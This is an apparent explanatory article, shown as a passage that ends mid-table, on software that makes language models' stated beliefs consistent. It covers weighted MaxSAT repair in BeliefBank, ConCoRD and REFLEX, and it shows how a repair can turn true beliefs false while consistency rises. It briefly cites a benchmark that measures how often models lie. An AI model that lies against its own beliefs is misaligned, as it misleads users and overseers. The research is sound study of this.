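# Coherence without truth: making a language model's stated beliefs consistent

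## Stated beliefs, consistency, coherence and truth

A language model is a program that learns to predict text, and people can ask it whether a sentence is true. When they ask about many related sentences, some of the answers usually contradict others. Since about 2021, researchers have built software that collects these answers, looks for contradictions and removes them by switching some answers between true and false. The answers then fit together better, but whether they are also more likely to be true is a separate question. Philosophers argued over a version of it long before language models existed, asking whether the fact that beliefs support one another is a reason to think they are true.

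Repairing a model's inconsistent beliefs sometimes works. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) built a system called REFLEX around a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. Their opening example is the question "Which animal gives live birth?", with "giraffe" and "spider" as the options. When REFLEX puts each option to the model separately, the model answers that both animals give live birth. It is more confident about spiders, so choosing the most confident answer would get the question wrong.

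REFLEX then prompts the model for reasons why each option might be true, and prompts it again to judge whether those reasons are true. For the giraffe, the model produces "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal". For the spider, it produces "rodents give live birth" and "a spider is a rodent". The model also labels "spiders do not give live birth" as true, which contradicts its first answer about spiders. A solver (a program that searches for the lowest-penalty way to reduce the conflicts) then relabels "spiders give live birth" as false, which leaves the giraffe, the correct answer.

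REFLEX makes the correction using only the model's other answers, and the correction is right because enough of those answers were true.

### What counts as a stated belief

Under Kassner and colleagues' deliberately simple definition, a model believes X if it answers "yes" to the question "Is X true?". They prefer "belief" to "knowledge" because the model's opinions may be wrong. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), an earlier system by an overlapping team, works in much the same way. It stores each belief as a sentence, a true or false label, and a number between 0 and 1 for the belief's strength. For example, ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9) records a fairly strong belief that poodles are dogs, while a false label on "a poodle is a bird" records the belief that a poodle is not a bird.

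A *stated belief* is a sentence that a model answers "yes" or "true" to when asked, whatever goes on inside the model. A *belief set* is a collection of sentences, each with the label that the model or the surrounding system gives it.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of belief. It measures how often models lie, so it needs to establish a belief for the lie to contradict. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues ask a model about the same proposition three times without any pressure to deceive, and they add two indirect questions for true-or-false propositions. If the answers disagree, they record that the model has "no belief". This rule is sensible for a study of lying but awkward for a study of contradiction, because a model that affirmed a sentence and denied its paraphrase would be recorded as having no belief rather than inconsistent beliefs.

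A drawback of the looser definition is that it doesn't cover the model's internal states. Kassner and colleagues make no claim about how the model inside REFLEX reasons, and there is evidence that a model can state a false belief while encoding a better answer internally. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three open-weight models. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The classifier ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably than any score the team computed from the models' output probabilities. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it once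 in 1,000 attempts.

A model can also assert things with little sign that it has changed internally to match. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to play historical figures, including Darwin. The model took on the character's identity in 98.4% of the test answers. They also used a probe, a classifier that estimates from the model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, the training raised the score of the character's outdated beliefs by only 0.05. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that such probes may track something other than belief, such as coherence or how likely a statement is to appear in text.

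In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) hold that an internal representation resembles a belief to the degree that it meets four standards. It should be accurate on questions where one would expect the model to be right, it should be coherent, it should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. They argue that coherence alone is too weak to pick out beliefs, because other properties of sentences satisfy it too, such as being believed by most Westerners. A method that searches a model's activations for something coherent may therefore find popular opinion instead of the model's beliefs.

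Stated beliefs still have some value as data. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief about the case, from some of its responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked responses correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. In the best models, one directly stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the number inferred from all the other responses. Weaker models did much worse on both measures.

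So what a capable model says is a good guide to what else it will say and do, at least in problems of this kind, though what it says about kidneys may still be false. Smolin and Wilder measure how well one response predicts another and leave open what kind of internal state, if any, a belief requires. Anyone who finds the word "belief" too strong can say "quasi-belief", as the philosopher David Chalmers does in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, without changing the problem of contradictory answers.

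### Consistency, coherence, accuracy and justification

A model's predictions are *consistent* if they violate no constraints. A constraint is a rule linking the labels of sentences, such as "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, call a prediction incorrect if it disagrees with what is known to be true, and call predictions inconsistent if they break a known rule. One can check whether predictions follow a rule without knowing whether any of the sentences are true.

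A set of beliefs is *coherent* if it is consistent and its members also support one another. "Paris is in France", "copper conducts electricity" and "seven is an odd number" are consistent, but none of them supports the others. Philosophers disagree about how much support is needed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the dispute through the twentieth century. A. C. Ewing required every belief in the set to follow logically from the rest, a standard that hardly any real set of beliefs would meet. C. I. Lewis required only that the rest raise each belief's probability. Suppose that John was at the scene of a robbery, owns the type of gun the robber used, and deposited a large sum of money the next day. None of these follows from the other two, but any two make the third more likely, so the set is coherent by Lewis's standard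 but not by Ewing's. People who study language models also use the term in different ways. Herrmann and Levinstein, for instance, use it to mean that beliefs are logically consistent or obey the laws of probability, that they stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and that they extend to logical combinations of sentences. Their definition does not require separate beliefs to support one another.

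*Accuracy* is how well the labels match the facts. Kassner and colleagues measured it with ordinary multiple-choice scoring for REFLEX. For BeliefBank they used F1, which combines the share of affirmed sentences that are true with the share of true sentences that the system affirms. They chose F1 because far more of their test sentences were false than true, so a system that denied everything would have scored well on the share of correct answers alone.

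*Justification* concerns the grounds for holding a belief. According to the encyclopedia, a justified belief is one that a person properly holds, given their perspective, for the sake of believing the truth. A well-supported belief may still be false, and a lucky guess is accurate without being justified. With a repaired belief set, the person who needs the justification is usually the reader deciding whether to accept the output.

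A coherence theory of truth is different from a coherence theory of justification, despite the similar names. A coherence theory of truth says that a proposition's truth consists in its coherence with some specified set of propositions. A coherence theory of justification says that a belief's fit with other beliefs justifies holding it, and it can still hold that the belief's truth depends on the world.

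Most modern coherence theorists defend coherence only as a theory of justification, not of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* recounts Bertrand Russell's objection to the theory of truth: "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with some set of propositions, but nobody supposes that it is true. Defenders reply that truth requires coherence with propositions that people actually believe, and no one believes that set. This reply is of little help in judging a language model's answers, since a model may well affirm a set of sentences that no informed person believes. Researchers who grade those answers against independently labelled facts are treating truth as separate from whether the answers cohere with one another.

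### The consistency score

Researchers measure consistency by counting violations, because a yes-or-no verdict is not much use for a belief set of thousands of sentences. The usual count goes back to Li and colleagues, who studied models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. If sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A, so a model that predicts one contradiction should also predict the other. One of their models broke this rule on 18.1% of all test pairs. But for many pairs the model predicted no contradiction in either direction, so the rule held trivially. Among the pairs where the rule applied, the model broke it 59.6% of the time.

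Both REFLEX and BeliefBank adapt the second kind of count, which leaves out constraints that hold only because their condition never arises. The violation score, written τ (the Greek letter tau), is

τ = (constraints whose condition the system believes and whose conclusion it does not) ÷ (constraints whose condition the system believes)

and the consistency score is 1 − τ.

If a system believes the conditions of 10 constraints but does not believe the conclusions of 2 of them, τ is 2/10, or 0.2, and consistency is 0.8. Adding another 90 constraints whose conditions the system does not believe leaves consistency at 0.8. Counting those constraints as satisfied would inflate it to 0.98.

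A system can raise its score in more than one way. Suppose one of the two violated constraints is "if a swallow is a bird, a swallow has wings", because the system believes that a swallow is a bird but denies that it has wings. If the system starts affirming that it has wings, 1 of the 10 applicable constraints is still violated and consistency is 0.9. If the system instead stops believing that a swallow is a bird, the constraint no longer applies, so 1 of 9 is violated and consistency is about 0.89. The two scores are nearly the same, although the second change turns a true belief into a false one.

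Some recent work uses "consistency" for other quantities, so the numbers are not interchangeable. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) asked models 350 questions along with four logical rewordings of each, such as double negations. They counted a group as consistent only if all five answers were correct, so a model that gave the same wrong verdict on every version would fail. Their measure therefore depends on accuracy, unlike 1 − τ. In tests from April 2026, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3% of the groups, which is still good evidence that fairly recent models contradict themselves. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) separates consistency from accuracy. It examines whether a model's responses about "true" and "false" add up as they should, and includes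 an explicit warning that the result does not rank models by factual performance.

The warning applies equally to 1 − τ, as a very small belief set is enough to show. Suppose that a model affirms three sentences:

- A whale is a fish.
- Fish have gills.
- A whale has gills.

The model believes that a whale is a fish, that fish have gills, and that a whale has gills. The only constraint that applies is that if the first two beliefs are true, the third must be true as well. The model's beliefs satisfy this constraint, so its consistency score is 1.0, even though only the belief that fish have gills is true.

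The set is more than consistent, because its two false sentences also support each other. The first two sentences entail the third, and having gills makes an animal more likely to be a fish. Errors of this kind are easy to find. In the illustration that opens the BeliefBank paper, Kassner and colleagues show a model that answers that a swallow is a fish and that a swallow has gills.

A second model affirms that a whale is a mammal, that mammals have lungs and that a whale has lungs. All three sentences are true. The matching constraint applies and the model satisfies it, so this set also scores 1.0. No one could tell from the two scores alone which model is right about whales. What must be added to a high score to make it a reason to believe the contents?

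## How repairing an inconsistency can replace a true belief with a false one

The model that classifies a whale as a fish scores 1.0 for consistency without any repair. A solver can also turn a partly correct set of beliefs into one that is consistent but wrong. When beliefs conflict, at least one belief or constraint must be false, but the conflict doesn't show which. The solver makes the change with the lowest penalty, so if the false beliefs have more weight than the true one, it changes the true belief to a false one.

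*Repair* means removing inconsistency by changing labels or dropping constraints, with no new information about the world. Database researchers use the word similarly. *A Formal Framework For Probabilistic Unclean Databases* (2018) defines a repair as a consistent database obtained from an inconsistent one by a minimal change. A *flip* is a change to one sentence's label during repair, and a *wrong flip* changes a correct label to an incorrect one.

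### From answers to penalties

BeliefBank combines the model's answers and their confidences with a list of weighted constraints. It translates the answers and constraints into clauses, which are statements of the form "this is true, or that is false". A solver then searches for the true/false labels that minimise the total weight of the violated clauses, which is a standard computer science problem called *weighted MaxSAT* (short for maximum satisfiability).

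For example, the belief that a poodle is a dog, held with confidence 0.9, becomes the clause "a poodle is a dog" with weight 0.9. The constraint "if a poodle is a dog, a poodle has a tail", with weight 0.8, becomes "a poodle has a tail, or a poodle is not a dog". Only one combination of labels violates the second clause, namely a poodle that is a dog without a tail. In general,

total penalty = weights of the beliefs flipped + weights of the constraints still violated.

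Suppose the model also denies, with weight 0.3, that a poodle has a tail. The solver would incur a penalty of 0.3 for affirming that a poodle has a tail, 0.8 for leaving the constraint violated, or 0.9 for denying that a poodle is a dog. The first penalty is the smallest, so the solver correctly affirms that a poodle has a tail.

This arithmetic predates language models. *Penalty logic and its link with Dempster-Shafer theory* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Lang and Schiex, 2013) formalises it as penalty logic, a name taken from earlier work by Pinkas. Each formula has a penalty for giving it up, and a formula with an infinite penalty cannot be given up. A penalty may represent money, inconvenience or uncertainty, so a low total is not necessarily a sign of truth.

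The *confidence weight*, which sets the penalty for changing a label or breaking a constraint, is usually an adjusted version of the model's raw confidence. BeliefBank multiplies the confidences by a factor that Kassner and colleagues tuned on a separate set of facts. In REFLEX, the raw scores cluster near 0 and 1, so Kassner and colleagues convert a raw confidence c into a penalty of e^(9(c − 1)). A confidence of 0.99 becomes a penalty of 0.91, while 0.9 becomes 0.41 and 0.6 becomes 0.03. The solver can therefore overrule a belief that the model holds with moderate confidence and incur almost no penalty.

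### Where the constraints come from

People supplied the constraints for BeliefBank. Kassner and colleagues chose 121 general concepts, such as "mammal", and collected facts about them from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. They turned these facts into rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and removed the false ones by hand. For rules such as "if X is a dog, X is not a bird", they assumed, as an approximation, that neighbouring categories in a taxonomy exclude each other. The resulting 2,612 constraints add knowledge the model may lack, but many have exceptions.

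Collecting rules by hand is slow, and each new subject needs new rules. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) presents ConCoRD, a system that instead gets its rules from a language-inference model, which predicts whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. In the paper's illustration, a question-answering model ranks Tbilisi first as the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia. The inference model detects the contradiction, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul.

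The inference model can assign the wrong relation to a pair of sentences or miss a relation between them. In one of Mitchell and colleagues' examples, the software turned a question about a picture and its answer into a badly worded statement. The inference model then missed the relations that could have corrected the answer "background" to "buildings".

REFLEX relies most heavily on the question-answering model, which produces and judges the premises and also scores how strongly they imply the conclusion. This lets REFLEX build a large network for any question, with over 350 sentences and 80 constraints on average. But some of the rules linking premises to conclusions are fallacies. One rule from the model combines "some people don't mind not moving for an hour" with "breathing is a kind of movement" to conclude that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

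The same mistaken idea can also appear several times in a REFLEX network, as an answer, a premise and a rule. In BeliefBank, a false answer is more likely to conflict with a constraint because the rules are hand-checked.

### The solution in which everything is false

A rule such as "if a poodle is a dog, a poodle has a tail" doesn't apply when its condition is false, so a solver could satisfy every rule of this form by labelling all the sentences about poodles false. This is the *trivial solution*. With rules like these, only the penalty for overruling each of the model's "yes" answers counts against it.

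Kassner and colleagues therefore added weaker rules that run backward, from a feature to the things that have it. For example, if X has a tail, then X is a dog, a cat, or something else on the list of things with tails.

An example with invented weights shows how these rules help. Suppose the model affirms that a poodle is a dog (weight 0.5), has a tail (0.9) and barks (0.9), but denies that it is a mammal (0.6). A rule of weight 1 requires dogs to be mammals. Without backward rules, the repair with the lowest penalty is to deny that a poodle is a dog, for 0.5. Two backward rules of weight 0.1 each, one for tails and one for barking, change the result if the model affirms no other animal on either list. Denying that a poodle is a dog would then violate both rules, raising the penalty to 0.7. Affirming that a poodle is a mammal has a penalty of 0.6, so the solver makes the correct change.

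The backward rules discourage the trivial solution of labeling every sentence false, but they still allow it. If every sentence is false, so is "a poodle has a tail", and the backward rule for tails no longer applies. The rules raise the penalty for denying that a poodle is a dog while still accepting that it has a tail and barks.

Multiple-choice systems can forbid the trivial solution. REFLEX places an infinite penalty on rejecting every option, and ConCoRD must return exactly one candidate answer to each question. But the solver must then choose an answer even when every candidate is wrong. In one of Mitchell and colleagues' picture questions, the right answer was "sheet", which was not one of the two candidates.

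In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) let models answer that a statement is entailed by a set of premises, contradicted by them, or unknown. A model that always answered "unknown" would never contradict itself. Their software falls back on "unknown" when a repair fails, so it could have made the answers more consistent just by giving that one more often. They checked, and the share of "unknown" answers changed by no more than one percentage point.

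### Two strong errors against one weak truth

Kassner and colleagues report a wrong flip in REFLEX on the question "Which type of water reservoir could always provide freshwater?" The options are river deltas, mountain glaciers (the expected answer) and tropical seas. The model strongly holds two false beliefs, that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide freshwater. Together they imply that river deltas are reservoirs that could always provide freshwater, which the model correctly denies.

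The published example doesn't give the weights, so the following ones are illustrative. Let each false premise have weight 0.9, the correct denial 0.6 and the rule that connects them 0.8. Leaving out the rest of the network, the solver has these choices:

| Repair | Penalty | Correct labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm the conclusion about deltas | 0.6 | 0 of 3 |
| Drop the rule | 0.8 | 1 of 3 |
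| Deny one premise | 0.9 | 2 of 3 |
| Deny both premises | 1.8 | 3 of 3 |

The solver chooses the repair with the lowest penalty, which changes the conclusion's label to true. Before the repair, one of the three labels was correct, and the labels violated the only rule that applied. Afterwards the labels satisfy the rule and consistency rises from 0 to 1, but all three labels are wrong. In this example, any repair with a higher penalty would have left more labels correct.

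A more confident denial would have changed the outcome only slightly. If the denial had weighed 0.85, the solver would have dropped the rule, at a penalty of 0.8, rather than affirm the conclusion. The correct denial would have survived, but so would both false premises. The solver would also have discarded a valid inference, since any reservoir does have whatever all reservoirs have. It would have rejected a premise only if the denial and the rule both weighed more than 0.9, and even then it would have corrected just one of the two false premises.

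The model has high confidence in the denial in this example. Under REFLEX's conversion formula, a penalty of 0.6 comes from a raw confidence of about 0.94 and a penalty of 0.9 from about 0.99, so a small difference in confidence is enough to determine which belief survives.

In the full system, the options also affect one another. On the same question, the model strongly believed that glaciers would not always be there, and the solver rejected the glacier option. Kassner and colleagues think this was arguably correct, given the word "always". But REFLEX must accept at least one option, so after rejecting glaciers, the solver had to accept deltas or seas.

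REFLEX shows its users the chain of beliefs behind an answer. Before the repair, a user would have seen a contradiction in the beliefs about deltas and had a reason to check them. Afterwards, the user would see two premises that imply the conclusion. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX had answered incorrectly and found that in about 30% of them, a false belief that the solver had failed to correct was a cause of the error.

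### Many weak clues against one strong truth

A repair can go wrong even when the strongest belief is correct. BeliefBank's solver adds penalties together, which often helps. For example, the underlying model's beliefs included both that a pine is a plant and that a pine is a vertebrate. The solver could have removed the conflict by marking either belief false. But the model's beliefs also included that a pine is a tree, so marking "a pine is a plant" false would have violated the rule that trees are plants, along with several others. The solver therefore marked "a pine is a vertebrate" false.

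The same addition led the model to believe that a rat is a cat. The model had correctly denied this, and a strong constraint against rats being felines supported the denial. But the model also believed that rats have tails, catch mice, and have other traits typical of cats. Kassner and colleagues explain that several weak constraints supporting the false belief together outweighed the strong one.

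These clues run from a feature to a kind of animal, as the backward rules do. Suppose the model affirms none of the other animals on the lists of things that have tails or catch mice. Each list then has a rule that stays violated until the solver affirms one of the list's members. If "cat" is on every list, a single flip satisfies all of the rules. Suppose, for illustration, that the flip carries a total penalty of 1.0 and each violated rule carries a penalty of 0.2. With four such rules, the violations add up to 0.8, so the solver keeps the true belief that the rat is not a cat. With six, they add up to 1.2, so the solver flips that belief and affirms that the rat is a cat.

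The mistake arises even though the premise, that rats have tails, is true. It comes from treating each typical feature as separate evidence, when the features tend to occur together. Many mammals have a tail, fur and whiskers, and an animal that has one of these probably has the others. Someone who already knew that a rat was a small furry mammal would learn little about whether it was a cat from hearing that it had a tail.

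Penalty logic has the same property in its simplest form. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues point out that if a formula with penalty 1 appears twice in a list, rejecting it incurs a penalty of 2. They defend this because they count each entry as an independent piece of information. In a list of a language model's answers, a second entry may only restate the first. ConCoRD removes duplicate constraints between the same statements and keeps the one with the highest weight, but this doesn't detect different statements that rest on the same fact.

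Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe an alternative that ranks beliefs in levels of priority, so that no number of low-priority clues can outweigh a single high-priority belief. This would have prevented the repair from concluding that the rat was a cat, provided that the denial ranked above the clues. But it would also keep a confident mistake in place against any amount of lower-priority evidence, however good.

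Mitchell and colleagues found that adding up violations can also count unfairly against a belief. Suppose a belief entails ten other statements, of which the model affirms nine and denies one. Affirming the belief violates one entailment, whereas denying it violates none, so the nine consequences the model accepts don't count in the belief's favor. If some of the ten entailments are spurious, they may lead the solver to give up a true belief.

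They therefore changed the scoring so that an entailment scores highest when the belief and its consequence are both true. This improved the results in most of their tests. But each consequence the model accepts now counts as evidence for the belief, so nine consequences accepted for the same bad reason would count as nine separate pieces of evidence for a false belief.

### When the cheapest repair is the most probable one

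Under certain conditions, the solver's choice has a proper justification in probability. Suppose that each of the model's answers has a known reliability p, the probability that the answer is correct, and give it the weight

w = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)),

which is the logarithm of the odds that it is correct. Reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 give weights of about 2.20 and 0.41.

If the errors are independent, the probability of a whole set of labels is proportional to a product with a factor of p for each answer the solver keeps and a factor of 1 − p for each answer it flips. Flipping an answer therefore divides the probability by p ÷ (1 − p), which subtracts w from the log probability. So the most probable consistent labelling is the one whose flips have the smallest total weight.

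The result also requires that the constraints are true and that all consistent labellings were equally likely to begin with. In database theory, *A Formal Framework For Probabilistic Unclean Databases* similarly connects the most probable database with a minimum repair, but Gui and Shen (2026) note in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* that this connection requires constraints with large enough weights and particular assumptions about how errors arise.

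In the simplest case, exactly one of two beliefs is true, and their reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. The probability that only the first is true is proportional to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the probability that only the second is true is proportional to 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Keeping the more reliable belief is right with probability 0.36 ÷ 0.42, or about 86%. Even when the reliabilities are known exactly, one repair in seven keeps the false belief and discards the true one.

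Now suppose the confidences are reversed, so that the model reports 0.9 for the belief whose reliability is 0.6, and 0.6 for the belief whose reliability is 0.9. The solver keeps the wrong belief in 86% of such cases. The total penalty is the same as before and the result is just as consistent, so nothing in the solver's output distinguishes this case from the previous one.

Many constraints are looser than this, because both beliefs may be false. A whale, for instance, is neither a fish nor a bird. With the same reliabilities, the chance that both beliefs are false is proportional to 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so keeping the first belief and rejecting the second is right with probability 0.36 ÷ 0.46, or about 78%. Wrong flips are common even where repair helps overall. In one of their tests, Mitchell and colleagues counted 723 flips for the better and 277 for the worse.

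Poorly chosen weights can also make the solver give up a true belief. Suppose that one belief has reliability 0.9 and two others have reliability 0.6, and that either the first is true and the other two are false, or the reverse. If the solver uses the reliabilities as penalties, the penalty is 0.9 for giving up the first belief and 1.2 for giving up the other two, so it gives up the first. With log-odds weights, the penalties are 2.20 and 0.81, so it keeps the first. The first belief is true with probability 0.144 ÷ 0.180, or 80%, so using the raw reliabilities leads to the wrong repair four times out of five.

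ConCoRD starts from the odds, as the theory requires, but uses a tuned setting to shift the balance between the answers and the constraints. REFLEX assigns each labelling a probability that falls as its total penalty rises, so the labelling with the lowest penalty is the most probable by definition. This probability is informative about the world only if the penalties reflect how often the model is right.

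Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose three beliefs with reliability 0.7 conflict with one of reliability 0.85, and either the three are true or the one is. If the three beliefs err independently, they are right with probability 0.69, and the solver is correct to flip the single belief. But if the model derived all three from the same idea, so that they are true or false together, the single belief is right with probability 0.71. The solver still adds up the three weights and flips the single belief, which in most such cases replaces a true belief with a false one.

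Gui and Shen identify a case in which repair is safe. They assume that every answer is equally likely to be wrong and that errors are independent, so the most probable labelling is the one that changes the fewest answers. For constraints that link two sentences at a time, they prove that choosing this labelling corrects a lone error if keeping the error would force at least two correct labels to change. The proof relies on the other answers being right, but in the river-delta example two of the three answers were wrong.

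### Earlier mistakes as context

BeliefBank can also make answers agree without the solver. Before asking a new question, the software adds three of the system's existing beliefs to the prompt. Kassner and colleagues call this *feedback*. The model that answered that a swallow has gills gets the question right when the prompt includes the belief that a swallow is not a fish.

A false belief in the prompt can also make the model replace a true belief with a false one. The model normally affirms that a poodle is a dog. But when the software added one of the model's earlier mistakes, "a poodle is not a mammal", to the prompt, the model denied that a poodle is a dog. The two denials are consistent, since anything that is not a mammal can't be a dog.

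One version of feedback picks the beliefs that would clash most strongly with a possible answer to the new question. This makes the context relevant, but a false belief is then most likely to appear in the prompt where it can do the most damage. There is no explicit penalty to weigh the old belief against the new one, so the log-odds calculation does not apply.

The two methods can also reinforce each other's errors. If the solver runs after feedback, it receives the denial that a poodle is a dog as a separately weighted answer. It has no record that the earlier mistake caused this answer, so it counts the mistake twice.

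Ordinary chatbots work similarly because they read their own earlier answers as part of the conversation. Salla and colleagues include this setup in their comparisons and warn that it may amplify early errors. Their own repair method also gives priority to earlier answers. When a new answer conflicts with old ones, the software first minimises the number of old answers it withdraws, and only then checks whether the new one has to change. This puts a correct later answer at a disadvantage against an earlier mistake, regardless of the model's confidence in each.

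Gui and Shen calculate how far one early mistake can spread when software accepts answers in order and never revisits them. To save time, such software skips any question that the accepted answers already settle. Suppose that three citation records, A, B and C, all refer to the same publication. The model correctly answers that A and B match, but wrongly answers that B and C do not. The software infers that A and C do not match, so it never asks the model about that pair. The three decisions are consistent, but two of them are wrong because of one wrong answer.

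The average harm from this depends on the form of the rules. If each rule links only two sentences and the questions come in random order, a rare error does no more harm on average than it would if the software asked every question. A mistake that would corrupt ten facts does so only if its question comes up before the other nine, which happens one time in ten.

Rules with two premises, such as "if X is a Y, and Ys have Z, then X has Z", give worse results. Suppose 100 such rules share one false premise, and their other premises are true but their conclusions are false. If the software accepts the shared premise, it ends up with 101 wrong facts, which are the premise and the 100 conclusions. Averaged across all random orders, Gui and Shen's formula gives about nine wrong facts for that single wrong answer.

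## What experiments show about consistency and accuracy

How often repair corrects a false belief or replaces a true one with a false one depends on the answers, the rules and the weights, so researchers have to measure it. Most of the published measurements come from BeliefBank, ConCoRD and REFLEX, all on language models that are small by current standards. All three systems made the answers more consistent, but the effect on accuracy ranged from a large gain to almost none.

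| System and test | Accuracy before and after | Consistency before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank, Macaw-Large | 69.3 → 85.8 | 72.5 → 96.0 |
| ConCoRD, Macaw-Large | 83.1 → 91.4 | 83.5 → 92.0 |
| ConCoRD, Macaw-3B | 85.5 → 93.1 | 87.1 → 94.7 |
| REFLEX, EntailmentBank | 79.4 → 79.9 | 87.0 → 96.1 |
| REFLEX, OBQA | 74.0 → 75.0 | 88.2 → 95.9 |
| REFLEX, QuaRTz | 80.2 → 80.0 | 85.7 → 96.6 |

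All figures are percentages. Accuracy means F1 for BeliefBank and ConCoRD, and the multiple-choice score for REFLEX. Macaw is a family of question-answering models, and Macaw-Large has 770 million parameters. In the tests shown here, BeliefBank and ConCoRD both tested Macaw-Large on yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants. REFLEX uses a larger model and was tested on three existing sets of 339, 500 and 784 multiple-choice questions.

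The gains can be compared only within a study. Before any repair, Macaw-Large scored 69.3 in the BeliefBank experiments and 83.1 in the ConCoRD experiments, on nearly the same questions. The two teams also report different sizes for the data. Kassner and colleagues count 12,525 facts and 2,612 constraints, while Mitchell and colleagues count 12,636 facts and 4,060 constraints.

### Consistency and accuracy at different speeds

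BeliefBank's final scores don't show that consistency improved much earlier than accuracy. Kassner and colleagues asked the questions in ten equal batches and ran the solver over all the accumulated answers after each one. After the first batch, the solver had raised consistency from 73.2 to 98.2, but accuracy, measured by F1, had risen only from 69.2 to 72.3. By the tenth batch, F1 had reached 85.8, while consistency had fallen slightly to 96.0.

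So the answers were almost fully consistent long before they were much more accurate. This is probably because a solver with only a few beliefs about an animal can easily satisfy the rules but has little evidence of which belief is wrong. As answers accumulate, a false belief conflicts with more of them.

Feedback, which adds the system's earlier beliefs to the prompt, can improve accuracy without improving consistency. When the software added three randomly chosen beliefs about the same animal or plant, F1 rose from 69.3 to 77.8, but consistency barely changed, from 72.5 to 72.3. Choosing the most relevant beliefs instead raised F1 to 79.5 and consistency to 81.0. Feedback and the solver together gave the best results, with an F1 of 86.6 and consistency of 97.0.

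The quality of the beliefs in the prompt also mattered. In one variant, Kassner and colleagues collected all the model's raw answers and then asked every question again, with relevant answers as context. F1 reached only 74.5, lower than in the batch-by-batch version, even though the context could include answers to any of the other questions. They attribute the lower score to the uncorrected answers in the prompts. In the batch-by-batch version, feedback had already improved the answers used as context for later questions.

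### Why most of BeliefBank's corrections were right

Macaw-Large's mistakes were unusually easy for a solver to correct because nearly all of them were false "yes" answers, such as affirming that a poodle is a bathroom. The model affirmed about 98% of the true sentences (its recall), but only about 54% of the sentences it affirmed were true (its precision).

The model's "yes" answers are much less reliable than its "no" answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences are true, which is close to the share in this data. With the recall and precision above, the model would affirm 98 of the true sentences and about 83 false ones, so about half of its "yes" answers would be right. It would deny the remaining 819 sentences and be wrong about only 2 of them.

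Exclusion rules, such as "if X is a bird, X is not a fish", are well suited to this model because nearly all of its errors are wrong "yes" answers. The model violates such a rule only by affirming two incompatible sentences, and the solver can fix the violation only by changing a "yes" to a "no". The same rules would not help a model that wrongly denied true sentences, because two denials never violate an exclusion.

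Mitchell and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. They ran ConCoRD again with only contradictions between sentences, and then with only entailments. For Macaw-Large, contradictions alone raised F1 from 83.1 to 89.2, while entailments alone lowered it slightly to 82.7. For the larger Macaw-3B, however, entailments alone raised F1 from 85.5 to 91.7, while contradictions alone raised it only to 86.5. Entailments can also expose a false "yes" when the model affirms a sentence but denies something that follows from it.

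BeliefBank's solver also benefited from labelled facts. Kassner and colleagues tried many values for the rules' weights and kept those that gave the highest F1 on 1,072 labelled facts about seven other animals and plants. These weights affect whether the solver keeps an answer or enforces a rule, so its choices depended partly on those labels, although it did not use the test labels.

### Test labels that came from the rules

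BeliefBank's accuracy scores depend partly on the same rules that its solver enforced on the model's answers. Kassner and colleagues first labeled by hand the test facts that no other fact in the set implied. They then applied the rules, which are implications and exclusions, to infer labels for the other sentences. They call the results "silver" labels because the rules have exceptions and some inferred labels may be wrong.

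A rule with an exception can therefore cause a newly introduced error to be scored as a correction. Suppose the rules include "if X is a bird, X can fly", and the test animals include a penguin. An annotator marks "a penguin is a bird" as true, and the rule then labels "a penguin can fly" as true. If the model correctly denies that penguins fly, the solver may change the answer to satisfy the rule, which raises measured accuracy while making the model less accurate.

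Greater agreement with the rules can't account for the whole improvement. The annotators labelled the starting facts without using the rules, Kassner and colleagues removed false rules by hand, and some labels, such as that a poodle is not a bathroom, are clearly correct. But without a sample of sentences that people labelled separately, we can't tell how much of the 16.5-point gain is greater truth and how much is greater agreement with the rules.

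### When better rules gave worse answers

Mitchell and colleagues ran a comparison that separates consistency from accuracy more directly. They ran the solver with the rules that ConCoRD infers and again with BeliefBank's hand-collected rules, which they call gold constraints. In both cases they measured consistency against the hand-collected rules, so one would expect using those rules to at least give higher consistency.

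| Model | Rules | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | None | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| Macaw-Large | Inferred | 91.4 | 92.0 |
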